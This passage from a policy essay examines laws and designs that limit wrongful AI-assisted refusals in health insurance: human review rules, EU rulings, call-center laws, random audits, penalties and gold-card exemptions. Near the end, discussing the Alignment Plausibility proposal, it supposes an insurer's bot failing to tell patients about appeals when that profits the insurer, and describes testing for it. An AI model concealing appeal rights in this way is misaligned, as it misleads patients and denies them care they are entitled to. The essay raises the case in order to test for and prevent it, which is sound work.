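Several states have similar rules for the insurers they regulate. Washington bars AI from relying primarily on group data, according to *5 states reforming prior authorization in 2026* (Becker's, 2026). Every forecast based on past patients uses group data, so the rule's effect will depend largely on how regulators interpret "primarily".

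### A human decision

Under the same Medicare Advantage rule, a physician or other suitable health professional must review any full or partial refusal based on medical necessity, whether or not the patient asks. Under Medicaid's managed care rules, only "an individual" with appropriate expertise may make a refusal, although KFF notes that the rules do not mention AI.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed physician or other qualified professional refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Regulators may inspect insurers' AI tools, and insurers must periodically review the tools' accuracy. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed their own laws in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) adds Connecticut and seven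 states that acted in 2026, for a total of 13 states.

| State | Main requirement of the 2026 law | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Only licensed health professionals may refuse care as unnecessary | June 11, 2026 |
| Iowa | AI may not be the sole basis for refusing, delaying or downgrading a request | July 1, 2026 |
| Alabama | Insurers must disclose AI use and certify their safeguards each year | October 1, 2026 |
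| Colorado | A qualified professional must review refusals before they go out | January 1, 2027 |
| Georgia | A licensed provider must review and approve refusals | January 1, 2027 |
| Utah | Reviewers must use independent medical judgment | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | A human must review any decision to pay a claim at a lower billing level | January 1, 2028 |

The new Illinois law concerns payments to doctors, but the state already required a clinical peer to make denials based on medical necessity. In September, Connecticut announced further rules for its state employee health plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*).

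Most of these laws forbid insurers from letting AI alone decide to refuse care, which few insurers admit to doing. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* cites a national survey in which about three quarters of health plans used AI to approve requests, but only 8–12% used it even to support refusals. Texas has a stricter rule. According to the American Medical Association, an automated system there may not "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", though insurers may use one for administrative support.

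Europeans have a broader right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people from decisions by companies or public agencies that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. However, an institution may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it. When the institution relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

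In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended this protection to some scores that a human uses. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the agency could explain the score, and it would have no duty to do so. The same reasoning seems to cover a company whose scores a health insurer nearly always follows.

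Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and since February 2026 institutions have generally been free to automate significant decisions. They must tell people about such decisions and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted, so an agency could automate a benefit decision based on income more easily than one based on a medical condition. The act counts a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so having someone merely click a button should not exempt a decision from these rules.

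### Employer plans and federal attempts to override the states

State laws leave out many Americans with private insurance. Most workers insured through their employers are in self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the claims and often hires an insurer to administer the plan. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a federal law, exempts these plans from most state insurance rules, and KFF expects it to override state AI laws too. If so, California's SB 1120 would protect workers whose employer bought a policy from an insurer, but not those whose employer hired the same insurer only to administer a self-funded plan.

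ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Labor Department has not explained what this means for AI. Under the department's existing regulations, someone who did not make the original decision must decide an appeal, and must consult a health professional if the refusal involved medical judgment. The regulations do not require a health professional to make the first refusal, so if a member never appeals, a professional may never look at the case. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks it is unclear how much the state laws will achieve, according to KFF Health News' *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance*.

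The Trump administration wants to limit these laws further. In 2025, Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and in 2026 the administration asked Congress to override "cumbersome" ones. KFF notes that the request contains no recommendations specific to health insurance. It would preserve states' general powers to prevent fraud and protect consumers, so the laws on insurers' AI might survive.

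Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI laws, and an executive order cannot repeal them. But Manatt's *Q2 Health AI Tracker* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is involved in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's general AI law. Colorado has since cut that law back considerably, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that AI executives met President Trump in late September and endorsed a federal policy of industry self-regulation, while California was adopting more AI laws.

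### An explanation

Medicare Advantage insurers must give "specific reasons" for every refusal. Ziegler argues that broad language and references to regulations have generally been enough to meet this requirement, and cites a CMS audit in which nearly half of the insurers had sent incorrect or incomplete denial letters. A patient told only that her care is "not medically necessary" does not learn whether the insurer doubted her diagnosis, wanted another test or never received her therapist's notes.

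Iowa now requires insurers to state the reasons for a refusal, the criteria they used and how to appeal. According to the National Law Review, they must send proof of the reviewer's qualifications to the doctor but not the patient, and they need not disclose any use of AI. Utah, by contrast, requires insurers to disclose their use of AI publicly, as PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* explains. A website notice that an insurer uses AI is little help to a patient who wants to know whether AI affected her case.

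In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check was entitled to an understandable account of how the check had used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

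The EU's AI Act adds a right to learn the main elements of a decision and what role a high-risk AI system played in it, even if a human made the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes systems that determine eligibility for public benefits and services, set prices or assess risk in health insurance, or triage emergency patients. Institutions must assign competent people to oversee the high-risk systems they use.

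The list covers the pricing of private health insurance but not the insurer's decisions on treatment requests, and a bot that sorts routine requests to a family doctor may not count as emergency triage. The EU has also postponed the main requirements for the listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

### A hearing before the money stops

Americans who already receive public benefits have a constitutional right to contest losing them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York City could not stop a family's welfare payments without first offering a hearing. The city already let recipients object in writing, but the court found this inadequate because many of them could not write effectively or get help, and because they needed to respond to whatever the official deciding the case thought important. The city had to give its reasons, let recipients speak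 and question witnesses against them, and have an impartial official decide on the evidence. An online form with fixed answers has much the same weakness as written objections.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing. It reasoned that these recipients were less likely to be destitute and that officials could decide their cases from written medical reports. Courts now weigh the person's need, the risk of error, the extent to which added procedures would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. A high error rate in an automated system can therefore strengthen a claimant's case for an earlier hearing.

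This constitutional right binds governments. In 1999 the Supreme Court held that private insurers were not acting for the state when they withheld payment for an injured worker's treatment during a review. The court has never settled whether first-time applicants for a benefit have the same protection as people already receiving it.

Members of most private health plans instead get their appeal rights from legislation, which lets them appeal to the plan and then, for medical disputes, to an outside reviewer. These rights usually apply only after a refusal, and patients have to know about them to use them. In a 2023 KFF survey that Ziegler cites, 35% of people on Medicare were unsure whether they could appeal, and another 7% thought they could not.

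### A person to talk to

On September 28, 2026, California's governor signed AB 1609, a law on reaching a human in customer service. It applies to private businesses with national revenue above $500 million and takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), customers must be able to ask for a human through ordinary words or menu choices. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. It should also keep each later wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour.

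The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of business groups that criticized strict time limits while legislators were considering the bill (CalChamber, 2026). The coalition argued that the limits would raise costs and push employees to favor speed over care, and that urgent problems should come first. The objection has some merit, since a rule that treats every call alike could make someone whose treatment has stopped wait behind people with billing questions. The final law is fairly flexible because a business meets its duties if it uses "commercially reasonable" standards designed to achieve compliance.

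Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The total could be very large if a court counted each caller who couldn't reach a person as a separate violation. If it counted the whole phone line as one violation, the fine would be at most 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The law also does not require the person who takes the call to have any power over the caller's case.

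The law does not cover public agencies, and it exempts hospitals when they communicate about intake, referrals, prior authorization and most other parts of care. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* describes a companion law, AB 1979, that requires clinics and hospitals to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when AI informs care. AB 1979 does not give patients a right to reach those clinicians quickly. An earlier law, AB 3030 (California Legislature, 2024), requires clinics and hospitals, with some exemptions, to include directions for reaching a person in messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information, but it sets no 15-minute target. Food delivery platforms must connect customers to a person promptly when automation fails, according to Customer Experience Dive, so Californians may be able to reach a person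 more easily about a missing meal than about a referral lost by a hospital's bot.

Spain's customer service law, passed in December 2025, sets a firmer time limit. Companies must answer, on average, 95% of telephone requests for a person in under three minutes, and may not rely only on automated service. The law covers large companies and suppliers of basic services such as electricity and water, which have until late December 2026 to adapt. Because it regulates companies, it would not help someone trying to reach a benefits office.

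The Keep Call Centers in America Act would create a similar right across the United States. Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and James Justice, a Republican, introduced it in July 2025. According to congress.wiki's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, businesses would have to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and, if asked, immediately transfer them to a human in the United States. PolicySoup's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

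### Cases that slip through

A rule that only a doctor may refuse care has no effect when a bot keeps asking callers for the same document or sends them to a website, without ever refusing them or transferring them to a person. Laws that cover delay, like those in Iowa and Washington, are more useful here. Under Medicare Advantage, a missed deadline also counts as a refusal that the patient can appeal, and under federal Medicaid law, people can get a hearing if the state does not handle their claims with "reasonable promptness".

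Both remedies work only if the person managed to file a request. Someone still stuck on the phone may have no claim or deadline, so a right to reach a human matters most at this stage. AB 1609 would help only if the caller knew to ask for a person and the bot belonged to a large private business. A European caller could argue under Article 22 that the bot's failure to transfer the call is an automated decision with significant effects, but the article was not written with this problem in mind.

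If a doctor signs off on an AI score, the signature may satisfy a law that bans only fully automated refusals. The Medicare Advantage rule is somewhat stronger because the insurer must also consider the patient's own circumstances. Utah requires independent judgment, which should rule out simply copying the score. Texas's ban on partly automated refusals could apply even if the doctor thought carefully, depending on where regulators draw the line between helping to make a decision and providing administrative support for it.

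Under the SCHUFA ruling, the outcome depends on how strongly the doctor relied on the score. Agreement with the score doesn't prove reliance, but a regulator could test for it by giving the same files to two groups of doctors and showing the score to only one group. If the doctors who saw the score refused 95% of the requests and the others refused 60%, the score would clearly be causing many of the refusals. Without such a test, patients will find it hard to prove that the doctor's signature was a formality.

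An approval that comes too late can do as much harm as a refusal, yet it counts as a success under most of these rights. Deadlines provide some protection. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to answer standard requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours. But an insurer can meet these deadlines by refusing a request, then approve it on appeal after the best time for treatment has passed.

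Compensation is also hard to get, especially from employer plans. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), one patient's plan had refused to extend her hospital stay after surgery, although her doctor recommended it. She went home and returned with complications. The Supreme Court ruled that ERISA blocked her from suing for the harm under Texas law. ERISA lets members recover the benefits they were owed, but this does little for a patient who can no longer use the extra days in hospital.

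*Goldberg* deals with delay better by making the agency keep paying until the hearing. This makes sense even for families who will probably lose, if wrongly cutting a family off does much more harm than wrongly paying it during the dispute. Continued payment also gives the agency a reason to hold the hearing quickly. It does not help a patient waiting for treatment to begin.

### Procedure or results

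Ziegler argues that regulators put too much faith in what she calls front-end procedure, the steps an insurer must follow before it issues a decision. Patients mainly care whether they receive necessary care, and the Medicare statute likewise defines what the program covers without prescribing how to make coverage decisions. Requirements for human review or individual assessment are therefore useful only if they make decisions more accurate, and CMS has offered little evidence that its rules do.

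Her best evidence is that the rules required little change. UnitedHealthcare, Cigna and Humana all say that humans already reviewed their refusals, yet all three face lawsuits over automated denials. CMS wrote that many insurers might already be following the practices it was about to require. Audits and fines also have a poor record. In 2018, the health department's inspector general found that CMS kept discovering the same kinds of violations in different plans each year.

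The refusal rate in Medicare Advantage rose from 6.4% in 2023 to 7.7% in 2024, the first year under the new rule. This fits Ziegler's argument but supports it only weakly, because nobody knows what the rate would have been without the rule.

Ziegler would keep the procedural rules but also put pressure on insurers over their results. CMS would collect the reasons for refusals and the outcomes of appeals for each plan and type of service, publish them in its plan comparison tool, and penalize insurers for inaccurate refusals. Patients could then avoid plans that often refuse the care they expect to need, and those plans would lose the fixed payment they receive for each member. She also wants more specific refusal letters and outside organizations to help people appeal.

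Ziegler expects insurers to behave better when they know someone is watching. She cites an internal UnitedHealthcare email about a working group that looked for cases likely to be appealed so that the company could correct them beforehand. This shows that scrutiny can change decisions, though here only for patients who seemed likely to appeal.

CMS has worried that patients would find so much data overwhelming. A more serious problem is that insurers can improve their numbers without refusing fewer patients. An insurer that refuses 100 of 1,000 requests has a refusal rate of 10%. If it starts requiring authorization for another 1,000 cheap services and approves them all, the rate falls to 5%, but the same 100 patients go without care and doctors have twice as many forms to complete. Penalties for inaccurate refusals would avoid this problem, but someone would have to judge which refusals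 were inaccurate. Experts can disagree, as the four cardiology experts who considered Little John Cupp's catheter exam did.

Procedural rules are easier to check in a single case. A judge may struggle to determine whether a scan was necessary but can find out whether a doctor opened the patient's file. Procedural rules can also help a patient whose request is pending, whereas published refusal rates mostly help people choosing a plan for next year. Someone who is already ill may be unable to wait or switch plans.

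People may also value a fair hearing for its own sake. Ziegler accepts this for elections, where a democratic process can matter more than who wins, but generally not for decisions about medical necessity. But she also wants patients to have more say in those decisions. She quotes the legal scholar Sylvia Law, who argued in 1976 that it is better for people to take part in decisions about their health services, even if experts could reach the same result more cheaply. A patient who loses after a doctor has listened to her and answered her points has at least had a chance to correct the record.

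Regulating procedure can also change results, because some procedures change an institution's incentives. *Goldberg* makes delay expensive for the agency, while a rule that requires only a signature costs an insurer almost nothing. Maryland is now trying something close to Ziegler's approach. Since June 2026, its insurers have had to report their refusals every quarter, and the state insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase without waiting for a patient to appeal.

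## Designs that reduce wrongful refusals

An insurer can follow every rule about human review and still wrongly refuse many people. The designs below change how a gatekeeper works or what its mistakes cost the institution that runs it. Insurers and Medicare have tried some of them, but the case for others is still mostly theoretical.

### Software that can approve but not refuse

In one simple design, the software can approve requests but must send every other case to a person. It will wrongly admit some people, because nobody looks at a request before the software approves it.

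The software still influences who waits and who gets refused. Suppose it immediately approves 90% of qualified patients whose doctors write full notes, but only 60% of equally qualified patients whose doctors write brief ones. If reviewers wrongly refuse 10% of the qualified patients who reach them, the wrongful refusal rate is 1% in the first group and 4% in the second, although the software has refused nobody. An institution using this design should check which patients have to wait for review.

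In June 2025, 58 US insurers pledged to reform prior authorization, according to CMS. *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), a presentation by the insurers' associations AHIP and BCBSA, lists one of the promises under the heading "AI Limited to Approvals". The promise is weaker than the heading, because it only commits insurers to having a qualified clinician review every denial based on medical necessity, which they say they already do. AI could still recommend a denial to that clinician.

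The insurers also promised that by 2027 they would give at least 80% of approvals in real time for requests that doctors submit electronically with all the necessary records. At the launch, Medicare's director said that more than half of authorizations still went through on paper, by phone or by fax. If that is still true, insurers could meet the target by giving at most about 40% of all approvals in real time.

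An insurer could also reach the target by refusing more requests. Suppose it receives 1,000 complete electronic requests, approves 700 in real time, approves 200 after review and refuses 100. Real-time approvals are then 78% of all its approvals. If it instead refuses 30 of the 200 requests it approved after review, the figure rises to 80%.

Even if insurers meet the target honestly, the typical patient may gain only about a day. KFF found that the median standard request in 2025 already received an answer in about a day. Patients who now wait much longer could gain more, but their requests may be the hardest to approve automatically.

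Progress since the pledge has been uneven. Insurers report 11% fewer prior authorizations, but HealthExec's *Insurance industry boasts 11% reduction in prior authorizations since 2025 reform rollout* notes that their update gave no figure for real-time approvals and left it unclear whether refusals had fallen. Thornton (2026), in *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms*, said that common standards for submitting requests for 66 services would take effect in January 2027. KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (2026) reports that eight of the original signatories had not joined that part of the plan when AHIP announced it in April, though one has since said it will.

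A separate federal rule requires many insurers to have electronic prior authorization systems ready by January 1. *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (Heath, 2026) reports a survey in which only one in ten payers was completely ready. *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Meta are among the large employers that agreed to reform their self-funded plans, which most state insurance laws do not cover.

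Doctors have reason to be skeptical of the new pledge. Insurers backed a similar reform statement in 2018, and groups representing doctors and hospitals say little came of it. Only a third of doctors in the AMA's latest survey expected the new pledge to make a meaningful difference, according to AJMC's *FAQ* (2026). The government has not published the progress dashboards it suggested at the launch.

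The pledge also doesn't stop an insurer from approving care and later refusing to pay for it. Jocelyn Austin, a New York woman, spent weeks in addiction treatment after her insurer, Independent Health, approved the admission. The facility later billed her more than $12,000 because the insurer had not paid. Independent Health said that the services did not match what it had authorized and that the records did not support the bill.

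### An exit path

A good exit path lets people ask for a person in ordinary words and reach one within a stated time. It should also transfer them automatically if they mention a danger sign, such as chest pain or a plan to end their life. Developers should set the list of danger signs in advance, because chatbots in the psychiatric triage test sometimes gave confident but wrong answers about emergencies.

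Many agencies are far from offering this. Ho and colleagues report that independent researchers made 2,000 calls to government offices in 2021, and that fewer than 40% of their calls to unemployment agencies reached a person. In Missouri, people lost food stamps for missing an interview that the understaffed agency had made almost impossible to schedule. A court ordered monitoring of how promptly the agency offered interviews and answered calls.

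In Medicare's WISeR pilot, a doctor who resubmits a refused request can ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the patient's condition. CMS requires the conversation to produce a decision, normally at once and otherwise within 24 hours. Patients cannot request the call, and the clinician works for the company that refused the request. Still, this is stronger than the insurers' pledge, in which they promise members staff to explain their options but do not say those staff can change a decision.

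The main worry is that too many people will ask for a person. Waits can grow quickly when a service is nearly full. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals, if a team can handle 60 calls an hour, callers wait four minutes on average when it receives 48 calls an hour and 19 minutes when it receives 57.

Putting urgent callers first protects them and adds little to everyone else's wait. If 10% of the 57 callers report danger signs and go to the front, they wait about one minute and the others wait about 21 minutes. This works only while few people exaggerate to jump the queue, so staff should check the reported danger sign at the start of the call.

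The bot can shorten calls, and so everyone's wait, by collecting details while people are in the queue. If this lets the team handle 75 calls an hour instead of 60, the average wait falls from 19 minutes to under three. The bot can also offer to solve simple problems, as long as callers can decline.

An institution could make an exit path useless by staffing it with people who have no power over cases, or who send callers back to the bot. Test calls can detect this. Ho and colleagues describe how government auditors began testing the US tax agency's help line in the 1970s. In the auditors' first small test, the agency answered 96% of calls, after about a minute on average, and gave correct answers 87% of the time. When staff passed harder questions to a specialist, only 79% of answers were correct.

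The tax agency disputed the auditors' methods, then built its own test-call system in 1988, which the auditors later found reliable. By 2023 the agency reported 91.4% accuracy on tax law questions. Similar calls to an insurer could show whether the person who answers can reopen a case, as well as how long the caller waited.

### Random audits of refusals

In a random audit, independent reviewers take a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed, and judge each against the coverage rules. This avoids the selective-labels problem of estimating the error rate only from appealed cases, which may not be representative.

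The audit can be fairly small. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin E at 95% confidence, auditors need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

cases. For an error rate of 20% and a margin of three percentage points, this gives

n = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.03² ≈ 683.

Reviewing about 680 cases would be enough even for the 4.1 million refusals that Medicare Advantage insurers issued in 2024, because the number of reviews needed hardly depends on the total number of refusals. If a careful review costs $200, a figure invented for illustration, the audit would cost about $137,000. Measuring each of 19 insurers this precisely would take about 13,000 reviews and cost $2.6 million.

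If nursing-home residents account for 5% of refusals, only about 34 of the 683 sampled cases would concern them, and the margin of error for that group would be about 13 points. To reduce it, auditors can sample more cases from small groups, then give each of those cases less weight when they calculate the overall rate.

A larger sample doesn't correct auditors' mistakes. Suppose the true error rate is 20%, but auditors miss a tenth of the wrongful refusals and label 5% of the justified ones wrongful. They would report 22% however many files they read. Having two auditors judge some of the same files would show how often they disagree. Mixing in approved requests and hiding the original decisions would keep auditors from assuming that every file was a refusal.

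Ho and colleagues argue that testing a whole system improves accuracy more than individual appeals and lawsuits do. In the federal case over Michigan's fraud software, the court refused to let claimants sue as a class, which left four plaintiffs. The outcome then depended largely on the wording of the notices they had received. Little of the case dealt with how the agency had designed and supervised the software, which mattered to everyone accused through it.

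Audited cases also make better training data than appealed cases. In the earlier example of two groups with 500 wrongful refusals each, successful appeals revealed 200 mistakes in one group and 25 in the other. An audit of 100 refusals from each group would find about 50 mistakes in each, so a model trained on the results would not wrongly learn that the second group rarely deserves approval.

If auditors choose some cases more often than others, developers can correct for this by weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. If auditors review 10% of refusals in one group and 2% in another, each audited case would count as 10 in the first group and 50 in the second. The training data should also include audited approvals, because a model trained only on refusals cannot learn which approvals were mistaken. Several hundred cases are probably too few to train a new model, but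 they could reveal that an existing model treats a large group badly.

An institution could hide its mistakes by closing cases without calling them refusals. WISeR's companies, for example, can "dismiss" a request with missing or invalid information without reviewing the patient's medical need. Auditors should also sample dismissed, withdrawn and abandoned requests. They should work quickly enough that correcting a mistake still helps the patient.

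### Paying for accuracy

Audits change little if refusing remains profitable. Payers can give a reviewing company a flat fee for each decision and deduct money for each wrongful refusal or wrongful approval that auditors find. Some insurers already pay EviCore a flat rate, which removes the reward for refusing but doesn't reward accuracy.

Penalties have to rise steeply as mistakes become harder to detect. Suppose a company under a savings contract gains G from each refusal, and auditors or appeals detect a wrongful one with probability d. The company must then return G and pay a fine F. On average, a wrongful refusal earns it

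(1 − d)G − dF,

so the fine that removes the profit is

F = G(1 − d) / d.

The table assumes a gain of $4,000, roughly what a WISeR company can earn by refusing a nerve stimulator.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $4,000 |
| 10% | $36,000 |
| 2% | $196,000 |
| 1% | $396,000 |

Without a fine, a wrongful refusal is profitable on average unless detection is certain. WISeR's formula has this problem because it takes back the payment after a successful appeal but adds no fine.

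A $396,000 fine for one decision would be hard to defend in court, and bad luck could bankrupt a careful company. Random audits would let the payer charge more fairly, based on the estimated total number of wrongful refusals. Suppose auditors check 680 of a company's 10,000 refusals and find that 136, or 20%, were wrong. The payer could deduct $4,000 for each of the estimated 2,000 wrongful refusals, or $8 million in total, instead of $544,000 for the 136 found. To allow for sampling error, it could charge for 1,700, the lower end of the estimate.

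A company penalized only for wrongful refusals would approve everyone, so the payer must penalize wrongful approvals as well. The payer must also count a late answer to a qualified patient as a wrongful refusal, or the company could avoid penalties by not deciding.

There is little direct evidence on how well such contracts work. Companies would probably demand higher base fees to cover the risk, and they would have good reason to contest auditors' findings. An independent body should therefore choose and pay the auditors.

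### A published threshold

An institution can also publish the costs it assigns to a wrongful admission (A) and a wrongful refusal (R), and refuse only when the probability of need, p, satisfies

p < A / (A + R).

Suppose a payer estimates that an unnecessary scan costs $1,000, including its price and any needless follow-up, while wrongly refusing a necessary one costs $9,000 in delayed treatment and suffering. The threshold for approval is then a 10% chance that the patient needs the scan. A patient with a 15% chance should get it, because the expected cost is $1,350 for refusing and $850 for approving.

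A payer that counted only its own costs might value a wrongful refusal at $250, which would put the threshold at 80%, and the same patient would be refused. Publishing the figures would let doctors, patients and regulators challenge that value. Contractors also have a financial reason to use the 10% threshold if the payer sets their penalties in the same nine-to-one ratio.

Every threshold implicitly puts a price on suffering, though many people will find it crude to do so explicitly. A more practical objection is that an institution can change the scores without changing the published threshold. If a new model halves every score, the patient with a 15% chance of needing the scan scores 7.5% and falls below the threshold. Auditors should therefore check whether about 15% of the patients who score 15% turn out to need the scan.

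A low score doesn't prove that a patient has no legal right to care. If 100 patients each have a 5% chance of qualifying, about five will qualify. When the law entitles those five to the service, a score below the threshold should lead to a human assessment or a request for more information, and any refusal should be based on the patient's own case.

### Exemptions for doctors with strong records

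"Gold card" programs exempt doctors from prior authorization when their requests succeed so often that reviewing them achieves little. These programs spare patients delays and paperwork, but they prevent relatively few wrongful refusals because insurers already approve most of these doctors' requests.

Texas passed an early gold card law in 2021. Insurers had to exempt a doctor from review for a particular service if the insurer had approved at least 90% of the doctor's requests for it over six months. The rules required at least five requests. Bowden (2023), in *Texas’ “Goldcarding” law*, reports that only 4% of doctors and other providers made enough requests to be evaluated for even one service, and 3% received an exemption. Of those evaluated, 74% passed. The main obstacle was the number of requests, because insurers required authorization for about 3,000 services and evaluated each one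 separately.

Small samples also make the result depend on luck. A doctor with five requests needs all five approved to reach 90%. If each request has a 90% chance of approval, the doctor would pass 59% of the time. With an 80% chance, the doctor would pass 33% of the time.

In 2025, Texas doubled the law's evaluation period to a year and required insurers to report each year on the exemptions they grant and deny, according to the Texas Legislature. Insurers must also count requests to affiliated companies, The Hospitalist reported, which should help more doctors reach the minimum. The law still covers only state-regulated plans, about a fifth of the Texas market.

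Texas gives exempt doctors a stronger guarantee than an ordinary approval. While the exemption lasts, an insurer cannot refuse payment for care as medically unnecessary unless the doctor materially misrepresented the care or failed to provide it. To end an exemption, the insurer must review a random sample of 5 to 20 claims and find that fewer than 90% met its criteria. The doctor can then ask for an independent review.

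WISeR's exemption rule avoids some of Texas's problems. Doctors qualify if they make at least 10 requests across all the pilot's services within a period of no more than a year and at least 90% are approved. The companies may accept a lower approval rate but cannot demand a higher one. An exemption lasts at least a year, during which a company can check up to 10 patient records. The first exemptions were due to take effect in July 2026.

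However, a WISeR company earns nothing from requests by exempt doctors. Suppose it has approved eight of a doctor's ten requests and refused one. Approving the last would raise the doctor's approval rate to 90%, and the company could then earn no fees from that doctor's later requests for at least a year. Refusing it would keep the doctor under review. CMS could remove this conflict of interest by deciding exemptions itself, using audited requests.

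Ravi Gupta, a doctor at Johns Hopkins who studies prior authorization, worries that large practices can more easily afford the staff needed to earn exemptions than small ones can, and that exempt doctors may become less careful about what they order. Random checks can limit this carelessness, though checking ten records a year will miss some of these doctors. If a fifth of an exempt doctor's treatments were unnecessary, a sample of ten would still meet the 90% standard 38% of the time.

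Exemptions can also make an insurer look stricter than it is. Suppose an insurer refuses 80 of 1,000 requests, or 8%. If it exempts doctors who submitted 500 of those requests and received 10 of the refusals, the refusal rate for the other 500 requests is 14%, although no patient is worse off. Regulators should therefore publish the number of exempt treatments alongside refusal rates.

### Disclosure and duties to the user

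A gatekeeper could begin by disclosing whom it serves. An insurer's bot might tell patients that it works for the insurer, that it cannot give independent advice and that they can appeal. Adding this notice costs almost nothing and could prompt some people to seek help elsewhere. The notice does not change the decision, though, and an insurer could put it in text that few patients read.

Lawmakers could go further and require the system to act in the user's interest. That duty would conflict with the gatekeeper's job when a patient wants care the plan does not cover, so a narrower duty to be honest about refusals and appeals is more workable. Developers' rules for operators and users already contain parts of this narrower duty, but a law could make it enforceable against the insurer.

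*Alignment Plausibility* proposes a way for regulators to check such commitments before and after a health AI system goes into use. Williams and colleagues would require the developer to present connected evidence on the values the system should follow, the training meant to instill them, and the oversight that would detect departures from them. The evidence would cover the whole product, including its instructions and controls, for a particular use and group of patients. A language model that passed the check for use as a therapy aid would therefore not automatically pass for use as an insurer's gatekeeper.

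Williams and colleagues compare this to biological plausibility, the requirement that the developer of a medical product explain why it should work in the body. They would draw the values from clinical ethics and from consulting professionals and patients. The developer of an insurer's bot might specify that it must never hide the option to appeal, show how training discouraged this, and test the bot in conversations where the insurer would profit if it didn't mention appeals. If oversight showed that the bot still wasn't telling patients about appeals, the developer would have to revise the training or the controls.

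Researchers can draw on decades of physiology research to judge how a drug should work, and many plausible treatments still fail in trials. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the tools for measuring alignment are much less mature. They argue that adopting the standard now would push developers to create better ones. That may be right, but until those tools exist, a persuasive account of good training could win approval for a system that treats patients badly.

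The proposal also leaves the choice of measures largely to developers, although regulators could set minimum expectations. An insurer could choose a measure that looks good without protecting patients, such as a low overturn rate. Clinical ethics, which the proposal discusses mainly in connection with mental health chatbots, does not settle how much a health plan should spend on one patient when other members share the cost.

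Regulators may also need to trust a gatekeeper less than a therapy chatbot. Williams and colleagues argue that filters on individual messages cannot prevent harms that build up over months of conversation, so regulators need reason to trust the model itself. An insurer's refusal, however, is a separate decision that the insurer can block, record and audit. Regulators could require every developer to report the share of refusals that independent auditors find wrong, along with any other evidence it chooses to present.
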